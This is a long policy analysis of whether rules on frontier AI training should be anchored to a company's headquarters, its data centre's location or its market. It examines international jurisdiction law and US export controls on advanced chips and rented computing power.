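# Corporate headquarters versus data centre location as the basis for AI jurisdiction

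## The company, the data centre and the market as bases for jurisdiction

A government that wants to supervise the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models has to decide whose training its rules cover. It can base this on the country where a company has its headquarters (the home state), the country where the data centre is located (the host state), or a country where people buy or use the model (a market state). The fact that determines whom a rule covers is called its anchor. The choice of anchor makes little difference if the company, the computers and the customers are all in one country, but if they are in different countries, each anchor can give jurisdiction to a different government.

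A developer, the company that builds a model, trains it by passing data through large numbers of specialised chips until the model acquires its abilities. Frontier training, the training of the most capable general-purpose models, takes so much computation that laws usually identify it by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments know of every frontier training run within their borders, assess its risks and satisfy themselves that it is safe and secure. According to the paper, the burden on industry would be small because only a few companies could carry out such runs in 2025, and only once or twice a year. A rule that applies during training also covers models that a point-of-sale rule would miss because the developer keeps them for its own use or thieves copy them before release.

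The same proposal covers systems trained in a state's territory "or by companies headquartered" there, and those two groups can differ substantially. Older, single-purpose AI systems typically ran on infrastructure inside one jurisdiction, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025). General-purpose models easily cross borders, and the laws on training and offering them may differ between countries.

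### One training run in five countries

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in country A. It uses a subsidiary in country B to rent chips from an operator, the company that runs a data centre or sells cloud computing from it. The operator has its headquarters in country C, but the data centre is in country D. The developer uses the chips over a network without possessing them, which is called remote access, and later sells the resulting model to users in country E.

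Discussions of national control over computing do not always distinguish these links. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a scheme by Hawkins and colleagues with three levels of "compute sovereignty": jurisdiction over the territory, the nationality of the cloud provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. In the example, these are D, C and the chip vendor's home country. None of the levels covers the developer, whose decisions a safety regulator most wants to influence.

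### Making rules, judging and enforcing

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes their definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to "make law applicable to persons, property, or conduct". Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, particularly through courts and administrative tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance.

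The limits on enforcement are by far the strictest. A state may make rules for conduct abroad if it has one of several recognised links to that conduct, as Ryngaert explains in *International jurisdiction law*. But it may not make arrests, seize evidence or inspect facilities in another country without permission. In the classic authority, the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless international custom or a treaty allows it.

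Country A could therefore by law require its developers to report every frontier run, wherever it takes place, and to halt the run on demand. Its courts could fine a developer that disobeyed, but its inspectors could not enter the data centre in D, and its police could not switch off the machines. A would have to enforce the law through the people and money within its own borders.

Orders to hand over data are a harder case. A could order the developer to produce training records from a server in D without any official leaving A. Western states increasingly issue such orders to internet companies, but Ryngaert considers the legality of these orders unsettled. Other states may also refuse to recognise a court judgment if they think the court had too weak a link to the case.

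### The links that support a claim

Territory is the least controversial link. Section 408 of the Restatement (Fourth), which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces, recognises a state's power to make law for "persons, property, and conduct within its territory". This gives D its claim. It may also give A a second claim if the developer's engineers sit in A and start the training run from there, because states have long claimed jurisdiction over acts that begin in their territory and finish elsewhere. It is less clear how much must happen in the territory. The Restatement requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. Ryngaert doubts that an email's passage through a local server is enough, but a training run that occupies a data centre for weeks is a far stronger connection.

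Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. A can invoke it against the developer, B against the subsidiary and C against the operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) calls operators "jurisdictional hooks", through which a government could obtain records, check a developer's statements about its use of chips, or enforce rules in data centres abroad. This could give the United States considerable reach, because its companies operate 48% of the non-US projects in the paper's dataset, measured by investment value.

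E has a territorial claim over sales to its own residents. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes Californian AI laws that work this way, applying according to the user's location regardless of where the company is headquartered or incorporated. To regulate the training itself, E can make safe training a condition of entry to its market, or it can rely on the effects principle, which section 409 of the Restatement states as jurisdiction over conduct that has "a substantial effect within its territory". The principle developed in competition law, where US courts accepted it in 1945 to reach foreign cartels. Ryngaert (2015), in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, records that other countries responded to such claims with "blocking laws", which forbade their companies to comply with foreign requests for evidence.

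| Country | Link to the run | Claim | What it can do on its own territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer's headquarters | Nationality: the developer's conduct anywhere | Fine the developer, question its managers, demand its records |
| B | Subsidiary that rents the chips | Nationality: the subsidiary's conduct anywhere | Fine the subsidiary, freeze its accounts |
| C | Operator's headquarters | Nationality: the operator's conduct, including in D | Order the operator to report on a customer or cut it off |
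| D | Data centre | Territory: what happens in the building | Inspect the site, seize equipment, shut off the power |
| E | Users | Territory for the sale, effects for the training | Bar the sale, fine any local business of the developer |

International law does not rank these claims. C may order the operator to hand over a customer's records while D's law forbids the disclosure. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a claim brings actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Other countries may also have claims, because the protective principle lets a state act against foreign conduct that threatens its security, and states have wide freedom to define such threats.

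A state can also base jurisdiction on the product. The US export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) covered "All U.S. origin items wherever located". The *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, also cover certain items made abroad with US technology or software, or in a plant built with them. Chips in D could fall under such a rule even if none of the five countries were the United States.

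Other governments have disputed this reasoning for decades. In 1982 the United States extended its export controls to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community (1982) replied that "Goods and technology do not have any nationality", and that American goods abroad gave the United States no authority over the people who held them. The Community also argued that the protective principle could not support the measures, because the United States had justified them on grounds of foreign policy, not national security.

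### Four meanings of headquarters

A company's "headquarters" can mean its place of incorporation, its main office, its place of management or the location of its ultimate parent. The place of incorporation is the country under whose law the founders created the company. The place of management is where senior officers actually take decisions, and the ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. The developer in the example could have its main office in A, be incorporated in a second country, be managed from a third and belong to a holding company in a fourth.

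The US Supreme Court faced a domestic version of this problem in 2010, when it had to decide which state the car rental company Hertz belonged to for the purpose of access to federal courts. The opinion, which Gillman, Graber and Whittington excerpt in *Hertz Corporation v. Friend* (2013), places a company's principal place of business at its "nerve center", where its officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. This will normally be the headquarters, but an office used only for board meetings does not count. The Court accepted that the test would sometimes give odd results, but preferred it because a simple rule reduces litigation and lets companies predict how it will apply to them. Under the older rule, only the state of incorporation counted, so a company closely identified with one state could rely on its incorporation in another where it perhaps did no business.

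For civil and commercial lawsuits, a company is domiciled under Article 63 of EU Regulation 1215/2012 wherever it has its statutory seat, central administration or principal place of business, so one company can be domiciled in three countries.

International law leans towards formal tests of a company's nationality. In 1982 the European Community relied on the *Barcelona Traction* case, in which the International Court of Justice treated the place of incorporation and the registered office as the traditional tests and found that others had not won general acceptance. For a rule on headquarters, incorporation is therefore the safest test in law, but it is probably also the easiest to change on paper. Real management and ultimate ownership are harder to change, but a claim of jurisdiction based on them invites objections from abroad.

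The objections have been strongest over subsidiaries. The 1982 rules treated any company that Americans owned or controlled as subject to US jurisdiction, wherever it was incorporated. The Community called this an attempt to impose American nationality on European companies, and the United States still uses the control test in its sanctions rules despite such protests. A less contentious option is for A to require the parent, its own national, to make the subsidiary in B comply. Several European states require local companies to watch for human rights and environmental risks in their global supply chains, and Ryngaert finds that these laws have met little international protest.

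### Five tests for an anchor

An anchor that does well on one criterion may do badly on another. One criterion is reach, the set of runs that the anchor covers. A headquarters rule in A covers A's developers wherever they train, but misses a foreign developer that rents chips in A. A data centre rule covers that foreign developer, but misses A's own developers when they train abroad. Reach also depends on the threshold, which sets how large a company or a run must be before the rule applies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours regulating the corporate entity, because thresholds for models go out of date quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that company-level thresholds can overlook small but influential developers, such as China's DeepSeek, and can catch big firms from other industries that are only trying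 AI out. Either kind of threshold can be combined with any of the three anchors, so this dispute is separate from the one over location.

The basis for jurisdiction affects what a regulator can see. According to the California report, one advantage of computation as a measure is that developers can estimate it before they build a model and data centre operators may be able to verify it. But the report advises against using computation alone. The developer normally holds the safety test results and the reasons for a decision to continue a training run.

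Stopping power is the ability to halt a training run in progress. The jurisdiction that hosts the data centre has it most directly, because the machines are there. The jurisdiction where the company is headquartered can order managers to stop and punish them if they refuse. A jurisdiction where the company sells its products can close its market, but it has no leverage over a developer that is content to train without selling there.

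The cost of avoidance is what a company must spend or give up to escape the rule. Reincorporating elsewhere costs little, while moving executives or leaving a rich market costs more. The cost of moving a training run to another country depends on whether suitable chips can be rented there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a prediction by Konstantinos Komaitis that burdensome British rules would lead online platforms to move their servers abroad. It also cites the EU AI Act, which expressly seeks to prevent circumvention by covering providers in third countries whose systems' output is meant for use in the Union. Under international law, a state may look through an artificial arrangement that has no business purpose except to evade its law. Country A could use that argument if the subsidiary in B were an empty shell, but not against genuine dealings between foreign companies.

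A regulator's help from abroad depends on how far other states accept its claim to jurisdiction. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* treated even a claim with a proper basis as unlawful if it was unreasonable, and listed factors for courts to weigh, such as the link to the territory and the nationality of the person regulated. The Restatement (Fourth) no longer treats this balancing as required by international law. In practice, acceptance is therefore largely political and depends on whether D admits A's inspectors or forbids the operator to answer their questions.

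### Denial and oversight

Much of the experience with these bases for jurisdiction comes from export controls, which aim to keep computing power from a rival. Safety oversight instead assumes that a training run will go ahead and tries to make it safe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore distinguishes domestic regulation, where the government has authority over local companies but limited reach abroad, from US chip controls on China, which constrain another state.

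To enforce export controls, a government only has to stop chips from being shipped or rented; it doesn't need to know what they would have computed. A safety regulator has to learn of a computing run, judge its risks and remain able to intervene until it ends. Export controls are therefore good evidence of which companies a state can bind, how those companies restructure and how other governments react, but poor evidence of whether a regulator can tell a dangerous run from a safe one. Evasion may also be more common under export controls than it would be under safety rules, because a buyer barred altogether has more reason to hide than a developer that can keep working if it accepts inspection.

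The two purposes overlap when a government uses denial as a penalty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that access to the latest chips could depend on participation in a system of safety regulation. Blocking exports comes too late for chips already installed abroad. Richardson and colleagues see the remaining way to apply pressure as going through the operators, though a government would probably have to negotiate this with the host state.

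## Legal texts that follow the headquarters: US controls on chips and remote computing

US export rules on advanced chips are among the most detailed laws that select companies by where they are headquartered. They target companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to these companies or their subsidiaries anywhere outside the United States. Since November 2026, suppliers have also needed a licence to equip a data centre that rents these companies large amounts of computing power. Between those dates, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could generally rent chips that it could not buy.

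### Buying chips and renting them

Export law deals mainly with goods that move. Under the US rules, a supplier exports a chip by shipping it out of the United States and re-exports it by shipping it from one foreign country to another. A change of user or use within a foreign country counts as a "transfer (in-country)". A customer who rents computing power receives the results of the chip's calculations but not the chip.

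In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud services falls outside the export rules. It confirmed this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Similarly, BIS did not consider it an "export" when a foreign user ran a program on an American server, as long as the user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

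BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the headquarters test, amending chip controls that the bureau had released a year earlier. From 17 November 2023, a supplier needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company, wherever the chips were delivered, if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A control based only on destination would have let a company in Shanghai take delivery through a subsidiary in Singapore.

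Combined with the 2009 opinion, the test treated buying chips and renting them differently. If the Singapore subsidiary wanted to train a large model, a supplier needed a licence to sell it the chips, but a Singaporean operator with no Chinese parent could buy the same chips and rent them to the subsidiary. On the usual reading, the chips then never went to a company that the test covered. The 2023 rule controlled who possessed chips, but a developer can do frontier training on rented ones.

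### A year of doubt over the 2023 requirement

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. For the most powerful category of chips, the rule moved the headquarters requirement from section 744.23 of the export regulations, which covers end users and end uses, to section 742.6, where it became part of a licence requirement for every destination. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Exporters then asked whether the older headquarters requirement had also lapsed, since its text was now part of the rule that BIS was not enforcing.

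A ruling by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, added to the confusion on 12 May 2026. The office found that the announcement of non-enforcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt of the law firm Holland & Knight, who describe the ruling in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), expected little practical effect because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

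BIS answered the exporters on 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirms that the headquarters requirement had applied throughout, to all destinations outside the United States. The requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, and the promise of non-enforcement excluded chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) concludes that the control is "entity-based" and advises exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate.

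The guidance made one concession, which applied "until further notice": "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise complied with the export rules did not have to stop using, storing or servicing their chips because of the guidance. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not explain who counted as bona fide. An operator with Chinese customers could therefore carry on for the time being, but could not tell from the guidance whether its business was lawful.

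The problem came from drafting and had little to do with the merits of a headquarters test. When a government puts a company-based duty inside a location-based scheme and then abandons the scheme, it is unclear whether the duty still applies. A safety law that combined the two tests would need provisions for each that could stand alone.

### The January 2026 list of remote users

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on sales to customers inside China and Macau. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews some applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The change covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Among other conditions, a seller's shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and an independent American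 laboratory must test the chips before export.

The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. In the application, the seller must list any remote users that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. A remote user in Germany would therefore be listed if its ultimate parent were headquartered in China.

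This duty comes closer than any other in these rules to what a safety regulator would want, because a data centre must name the companies behind remote access. But the list includes only identities, with no information about models, tests or risks. The duty also applies only to chips that a seller wants to export to China or Macau under the relaxed policy.

The relaxation did not extend to Chinese companies abroad, because BIS kept its presumption of denial for companies outside the D:5 countries and Macau whose headquarters or parent is inside them. An H200 going to a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai could therefore qualify for case-by-case review, while the same chip going to that company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur would face a presumption of denial. The headquarters test made the rules stricter for Chinese companies abroad than at home. A safety regulator would have little reason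 to copy that result, since neither location makes a model safer.

### Section 744.24 and rented computing power

BIS filed the rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so BIS could put it into force before considering public comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bureau relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment. In a press release, BIS (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and says its purpose is to stop companies from circumventing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

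The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will give a covered company direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power. A covered company is again one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case, so the section does not ban such access outright.

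Under section 744.24, the restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data centre can be in any foreign country. The section covers a data centre in Norway if it has a large Chinese customer, but not if all its customers are Norwegian. This differs from Johnson's description of the restriction as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

BIS attached the licence to the movement of the chip and made a planned rental a reason for requiring one. Some news coverage describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but BIS did not declare that renting out a chip exports it. Doing so would have directly contradicted its opinions of 2009 and 2014. Wiley's lawyers accordingly write that the rule narrows the old exception for cloud computing but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

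US export law defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer when a person deliberately avoids the facts. A chip seller who is told that a new data centre has a Chinese anchor tenant clearly has knowledge. A seller who sees strong signs of such a tenant and chooses not to ask probably does too. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places.

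A volume of computing power is significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP, the US measure of chip power, is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count can cover a single data centre or several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among linked data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered companies from the rest.

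It is less clear whether operators should count customers separately or together. BIS's explanation refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to computing power for "companies". If operators count each customer separately, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups could each rent just under the limit from one data centre. If they add customers together, two medium-sized tenants could trigger the licence requirement. The firm suggests that industry consider commenting on both the threshold and the method of aggregation.

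Section 744.24 also applies to changes after delivery. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and two years later rents most of them to a company with a Chinese parent. Once the rented computing power exceeds the threshold, the change of use is a transfer within Thailand and requires a licence. According to BIS, the duty falls on the owner or operator of the data centre, or on whoever else makes the transfer, even if they took no part in the original sale.

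BIS also does not let foreign manufacturers rely on the usual exception for foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American content. If someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use, a US-origin chip still requires a licence even after a foreign company has built it into its own server.

Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". For operators with installed equipment, the main risk is therefore to future deliveries. This could be serious for a cloud company that replaces its chips every few years, but less so for one that has already bought everything it needs. A separate clause allows some shipments already in transit to be completed within 30 days.

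BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a danger to national security. The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, so the location of its headquarters is no longer enough to determine whether the controls apply. An operator must work out whether a Chinese social media company is ranking videos or training a language model, since both can run on the same type of hardware. The developer holds most of the facts about the workload, which makes the exemption hard for an export regulator to enforce and would cause a safety regulator the same problem with every customer.

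### Licences for five more countries

The same rule introduced a requirement based on location. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement, but their suppliers must file reports, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The headquarters test therefore favours American companies. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian or British competitor had identical data centres in Malaysia, only the competitor's supplier would need a licence.

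BIS attaches the exemption to the requirement for the five countries and not to section 744.24, so the American company would apparently still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a covered Chinese customer. The US government treats an American parent as enough assurance that the chips will stay where they are, but not that the customers will be acceptable.

BIS also announced that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", which could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It could also add foreign persons involved in evasion to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. These threats suggest that the US government doubts it can find hidden customers in Malaysia or Singapore without local help. A home state that wanted to oversee its developers' training runs abroad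 would need much the same help, but might get it more easily by offering to share what it learned.

### The threshold as a number of chips

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips in their faster server version. Each performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at full speed, without the shortcuts for sparse data that double the advertised figure, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is also about 760 chips for the H200, which has more memory but the same arithmetic speed, and roughly 570 for AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900.

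To find out how large a model these chips could train, TPP has to be turned back into operations. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Real training runs achieve only part of a chip's theoretical speed because chips wait for data and for each other. Assuming that a run achieves 40% of it and lasts 90 days, the total is:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

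The last figure is the number of seconds in a day. The result does not depend on the brand of chip, provided that the developer trains at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision it would be about twice as high, since halving the bit length allows twice as many operations for the same TPP.

Safety laws set their thresholds higher. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. The table uses the same assumptions for all three amounts.

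| Training run of 90 days | Computing power needed | Approximate number of H100s | Multiple of the US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 12 million TPP | 760 | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 51 million TPP | 3,250 | 4.3 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | 514 million TPP | 32,500 | 43 |

A covered company that rented just under 12,000,000 TPP would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Section 744.24 therefore covers data centres well below the size needed to complete a frontier training run in a normal time. That makes sense for a policy of denial, but safety oversight at the same level would cover many projects that current safety laws do not.

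A FLOP threshold measures the total computation performed, which the developer knows but the operator may have to estimate, whereas TPP measures capacity, which the operator can calculate from the lease before the customer runs anything. This would help a regulator that wanted early warning. But a regulator can infer little from capacity about how the chips will be used. The same 760 chips could train a model, run an existing one for users or stand idle, and BIS intends to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models.

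A developer could try to stay under the threshold by renting from several independent operators. Four or five data centres, each just below the limit, would together have enough capacity for a 10^25 run in about 90 days. But training one model across them would require constant, fast data exchange, which might make them "linked". It is unclear whether BIS would consider them linked if the customer's software connected them without the operators' involvement, and this could matter a good deal as methods for distributed training improve.

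### An undefined headquarters

The rules depend heavily on the word "headquartered", but BIS does not define it in its May 2026 guidance. The January 2026 amendments use the word for buyers, remote users and testing laboratories without defining it, and the official summary of the November rule does not define it either. The law firms advise exporters to investigate ownership and corporate structure, but they do not offer a test for deciding which of a company's offices is its headquarters.

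A test based on incorporation alone would probably be too narrow for BIS's purpose. The parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, which is not in Country Group D:5, and a chip control that missed them would be of little use against China. BIS presumably takes a company's headquarters to be the place where it is actually managed, perhaps something like the "nerve center" in the US Supreme Court's *Hertz* decision. If so, a company could try to leave the category by moving its senior managers, and an exporter would have to judge whether the move was real.

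Adding the ultimate parent to the test makes the rule harder to evade through subsidiaries, but the results can be surprising. Volvo has its headquarters in Sweden, but the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) used Volvo as an example of a company that the January 2025 rule would have treated as Chinese, with limited access to chips. A safety regulator might prefer to treat Volvo as Swedish if Swedish managers decided what it trained. The ultimate parent can formally overrule a subsidiary, but may know little about its training runs.

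The test can also fail when no single shareholder controls the company. Suppose three Chinese companies each own 20% of a cloud company in Singapore and the remaining shares are widely spread. Chinese companies then own 60% of it, but it may have no ultimate parent except itself. In a joint venture with two equal owners, one Chinese and one Saudi, it is unclear which, if either, is the ultimate parent.

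BIS issued its "affiliates rule" in September 2025 to deal with such cases. The rule extended the restrictions on Entity List companies to any company in which they held 50% or more, directly or indirectly, with the shares of several listed owners added together. In the Singapore example, the rule would have extended these restrictions to the cloud company if all three shareholders were on the list, but not if none were, because it applied based on whether the owners were listed, not whether they were Chinese. BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, after the United States and China agreed a trade truce, and the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026.

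A 50% ownership threshold is easy to apply once the shareholders are known, but owners can avoid it by holding 49%. A test of control is better at catching a minority owner who appoints the managers, but it leads to more argument about the facts. In its January 2026 rule, BIS combined a control test with a headquarters test for the testing laboratories it relied on for information. A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must not be under the control of a company from a D:5 country or Macau, and may have no financial interest in any party to the sale.

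For safety oversight, the most useful of these tests would identify who can order a training run to stop. This favours a test based on control and management over one based on shareholding. Country A could avoid some of the difficulty by requiring each frontier developer to name the company and the officers who make that decision. Chip sellers and cloud operators would then not have to work out the developer's corporate structure themselves.

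### Where the legal power comes from

A company's headquarters determines whether these rules target it, but the United States bases its claim to authority over the company on the chips. If a Chinese developer rents chips from a Malaysian operator in Malaysia, for example, the United States is neither the home state nor the host state, and it may not be a market state either.

The Export Control Reform Act authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of "items subject to U.S. jurisdiction", which include American chips abroad and many foreign-made ones. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign-direct product rule for advanced computing. That reach matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that Nvidia designs.

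Whether section 744.24 applies therefore depends on the product. If the Malaysian operator bought only Chinese chips, made without controlled American technology, it could rent them to the same developer without asking BIS. The section also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, since chips that stay there are not exported, re-exported or transferred in a foreign country. All these training runs might carry the same safety risk.

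The legal duties fall mostly on companies other than the developer. An American chipmaker must obtain a licence before it ships the chips, and a foreign operator must obtain one before it changes how the chips are used. BIS can punish both by cutting off supplies. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes this as an exchange in which data centre operators carry out due diligence to get access to controlled hardware.

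The US rules are thus weaker evidence for oversight by headquarters than their wording suggests. They show that a government can base a worldwide rule on the location of headquarters and ultimate parents, and can make suppliers and operators responsible for applying it, but not that a home state can supervise its own developers abroad, because China, the home state here, is not involved. A country that regulated its own companies would have a firmer basis in international law than the United States has here. But few countries could put the same pressure on a foreign operator, because few control a product that the operator cannot easily replace.

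### Objections from industry and other governments

Cloud companies objected to customer checks before the November rule existed. SemiAnalysis argued that the January 2025 rule would make confidential computing "effectively illegal", because providers would have to track what customers were doing on clusters of more than 10,000 chips. Section 744.24 applies to clusters starting at less than a tenth of that size. To apply its threshold, an operator needs to know only who the customer is and how much power they rent, but the exemption for recommender systems gives the operator a reason to ask what the customer is running.

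The costs may already be considerable. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises data from the research firm of that name, gives a figure of $12.58 billion for AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure covers barely two weeks, and much of the delayed business could resume if BIS grants licences. Still, it suggests that operators and customers took the headquarters test seriously as soon as it applied to rentals.

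The sharpest legal dispute concerns data centres that were renting to Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster writes that the BIS rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these earlier deployments. Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, under which renting computing power to a customer is not an export to that customer, and the May 2026 guidance, under which bona fide operators did not have to stop.

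The older requirement could be read differently, because it covered chips "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries. BIS could argue that a data centre built around one Chinese tenant held chips for that tenant, whoever owned them. That argument would be much weaker for a general cloud service whose Chinese customers came and went. The distinction matters a good deal to operators because, on BIS's view, past sales could have been violations, and a licence application might draw attention to them.

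Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. The fellow's complaint is about expertise and procedure. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule and raise any problems the drafters missed.

Governments have been cautious or hostile. A day after the rule's release, Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Singapore was assessing its effects, and the region's data centre boom could suffer. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Neither government refused to cooperate with safety inspections, which the United States did not propose. But any system that followed Chinese developers to data centres in Southeast Asia would need both countries'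 cooperation, and the November rule gives China a reason to see questions about its companies' computing as part of a trade conflict.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training models in China and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That could serve the aims of export controls if chips in China are fewer or slower, but it would reduce outside oversight, because neither a foreign operator nor a foreign host state could directly observe the training.

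## Legal texts that follow the data centre or the market

A rule based on location avoids most questions about a company's nationality, because a regulator only has to establish where the chips are. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took this approach further than any other US chip control. It sorted countries into groups and limited the computing power that could go to most of them. But it also relied on companies' headquarters at almost every step. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply.

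### Tiers and caps in the Diffusion Rule

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, capped exports to about 120 other countries, and barred exports to stated adversaries such as China and Russia.

The exemption applied only if the data centre was in an allied country and the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent were in the United States or an allied country. A French company could therefore use it to equip a data centre near Paris, but a Malaysian company building in the same place could not.

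Large operators headquartered in the United States or an allied country could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in the middle group of countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. Operators headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

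An American operator with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 70,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about 42 days. The cap would therefore have limited the share of the industry that moved to Malaysia, but would not have kept frontier training out of the country. The number of chips allowed there would also have risen whenever the operator built more in the United States.

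Operators headquartered in the middle group faced fixed limits instead of percentages. With a national authorisation, such an operator could have installed roughly 320,000 H100s in a given country by the end of 2027. Most other buyers would have shared a national allowance of about 50,000. So the limit on a data centre in Malaysia depended on who owned it, even though the rule was mainly meant to control where computing power went.

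The rule also covered models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes new controls on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and new security requirements for storing advanced chips. The weight controls applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had used more than 10^26 operations. These provisions came closest to safety oversight, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. But they addressed theft and transfer, and would not have required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

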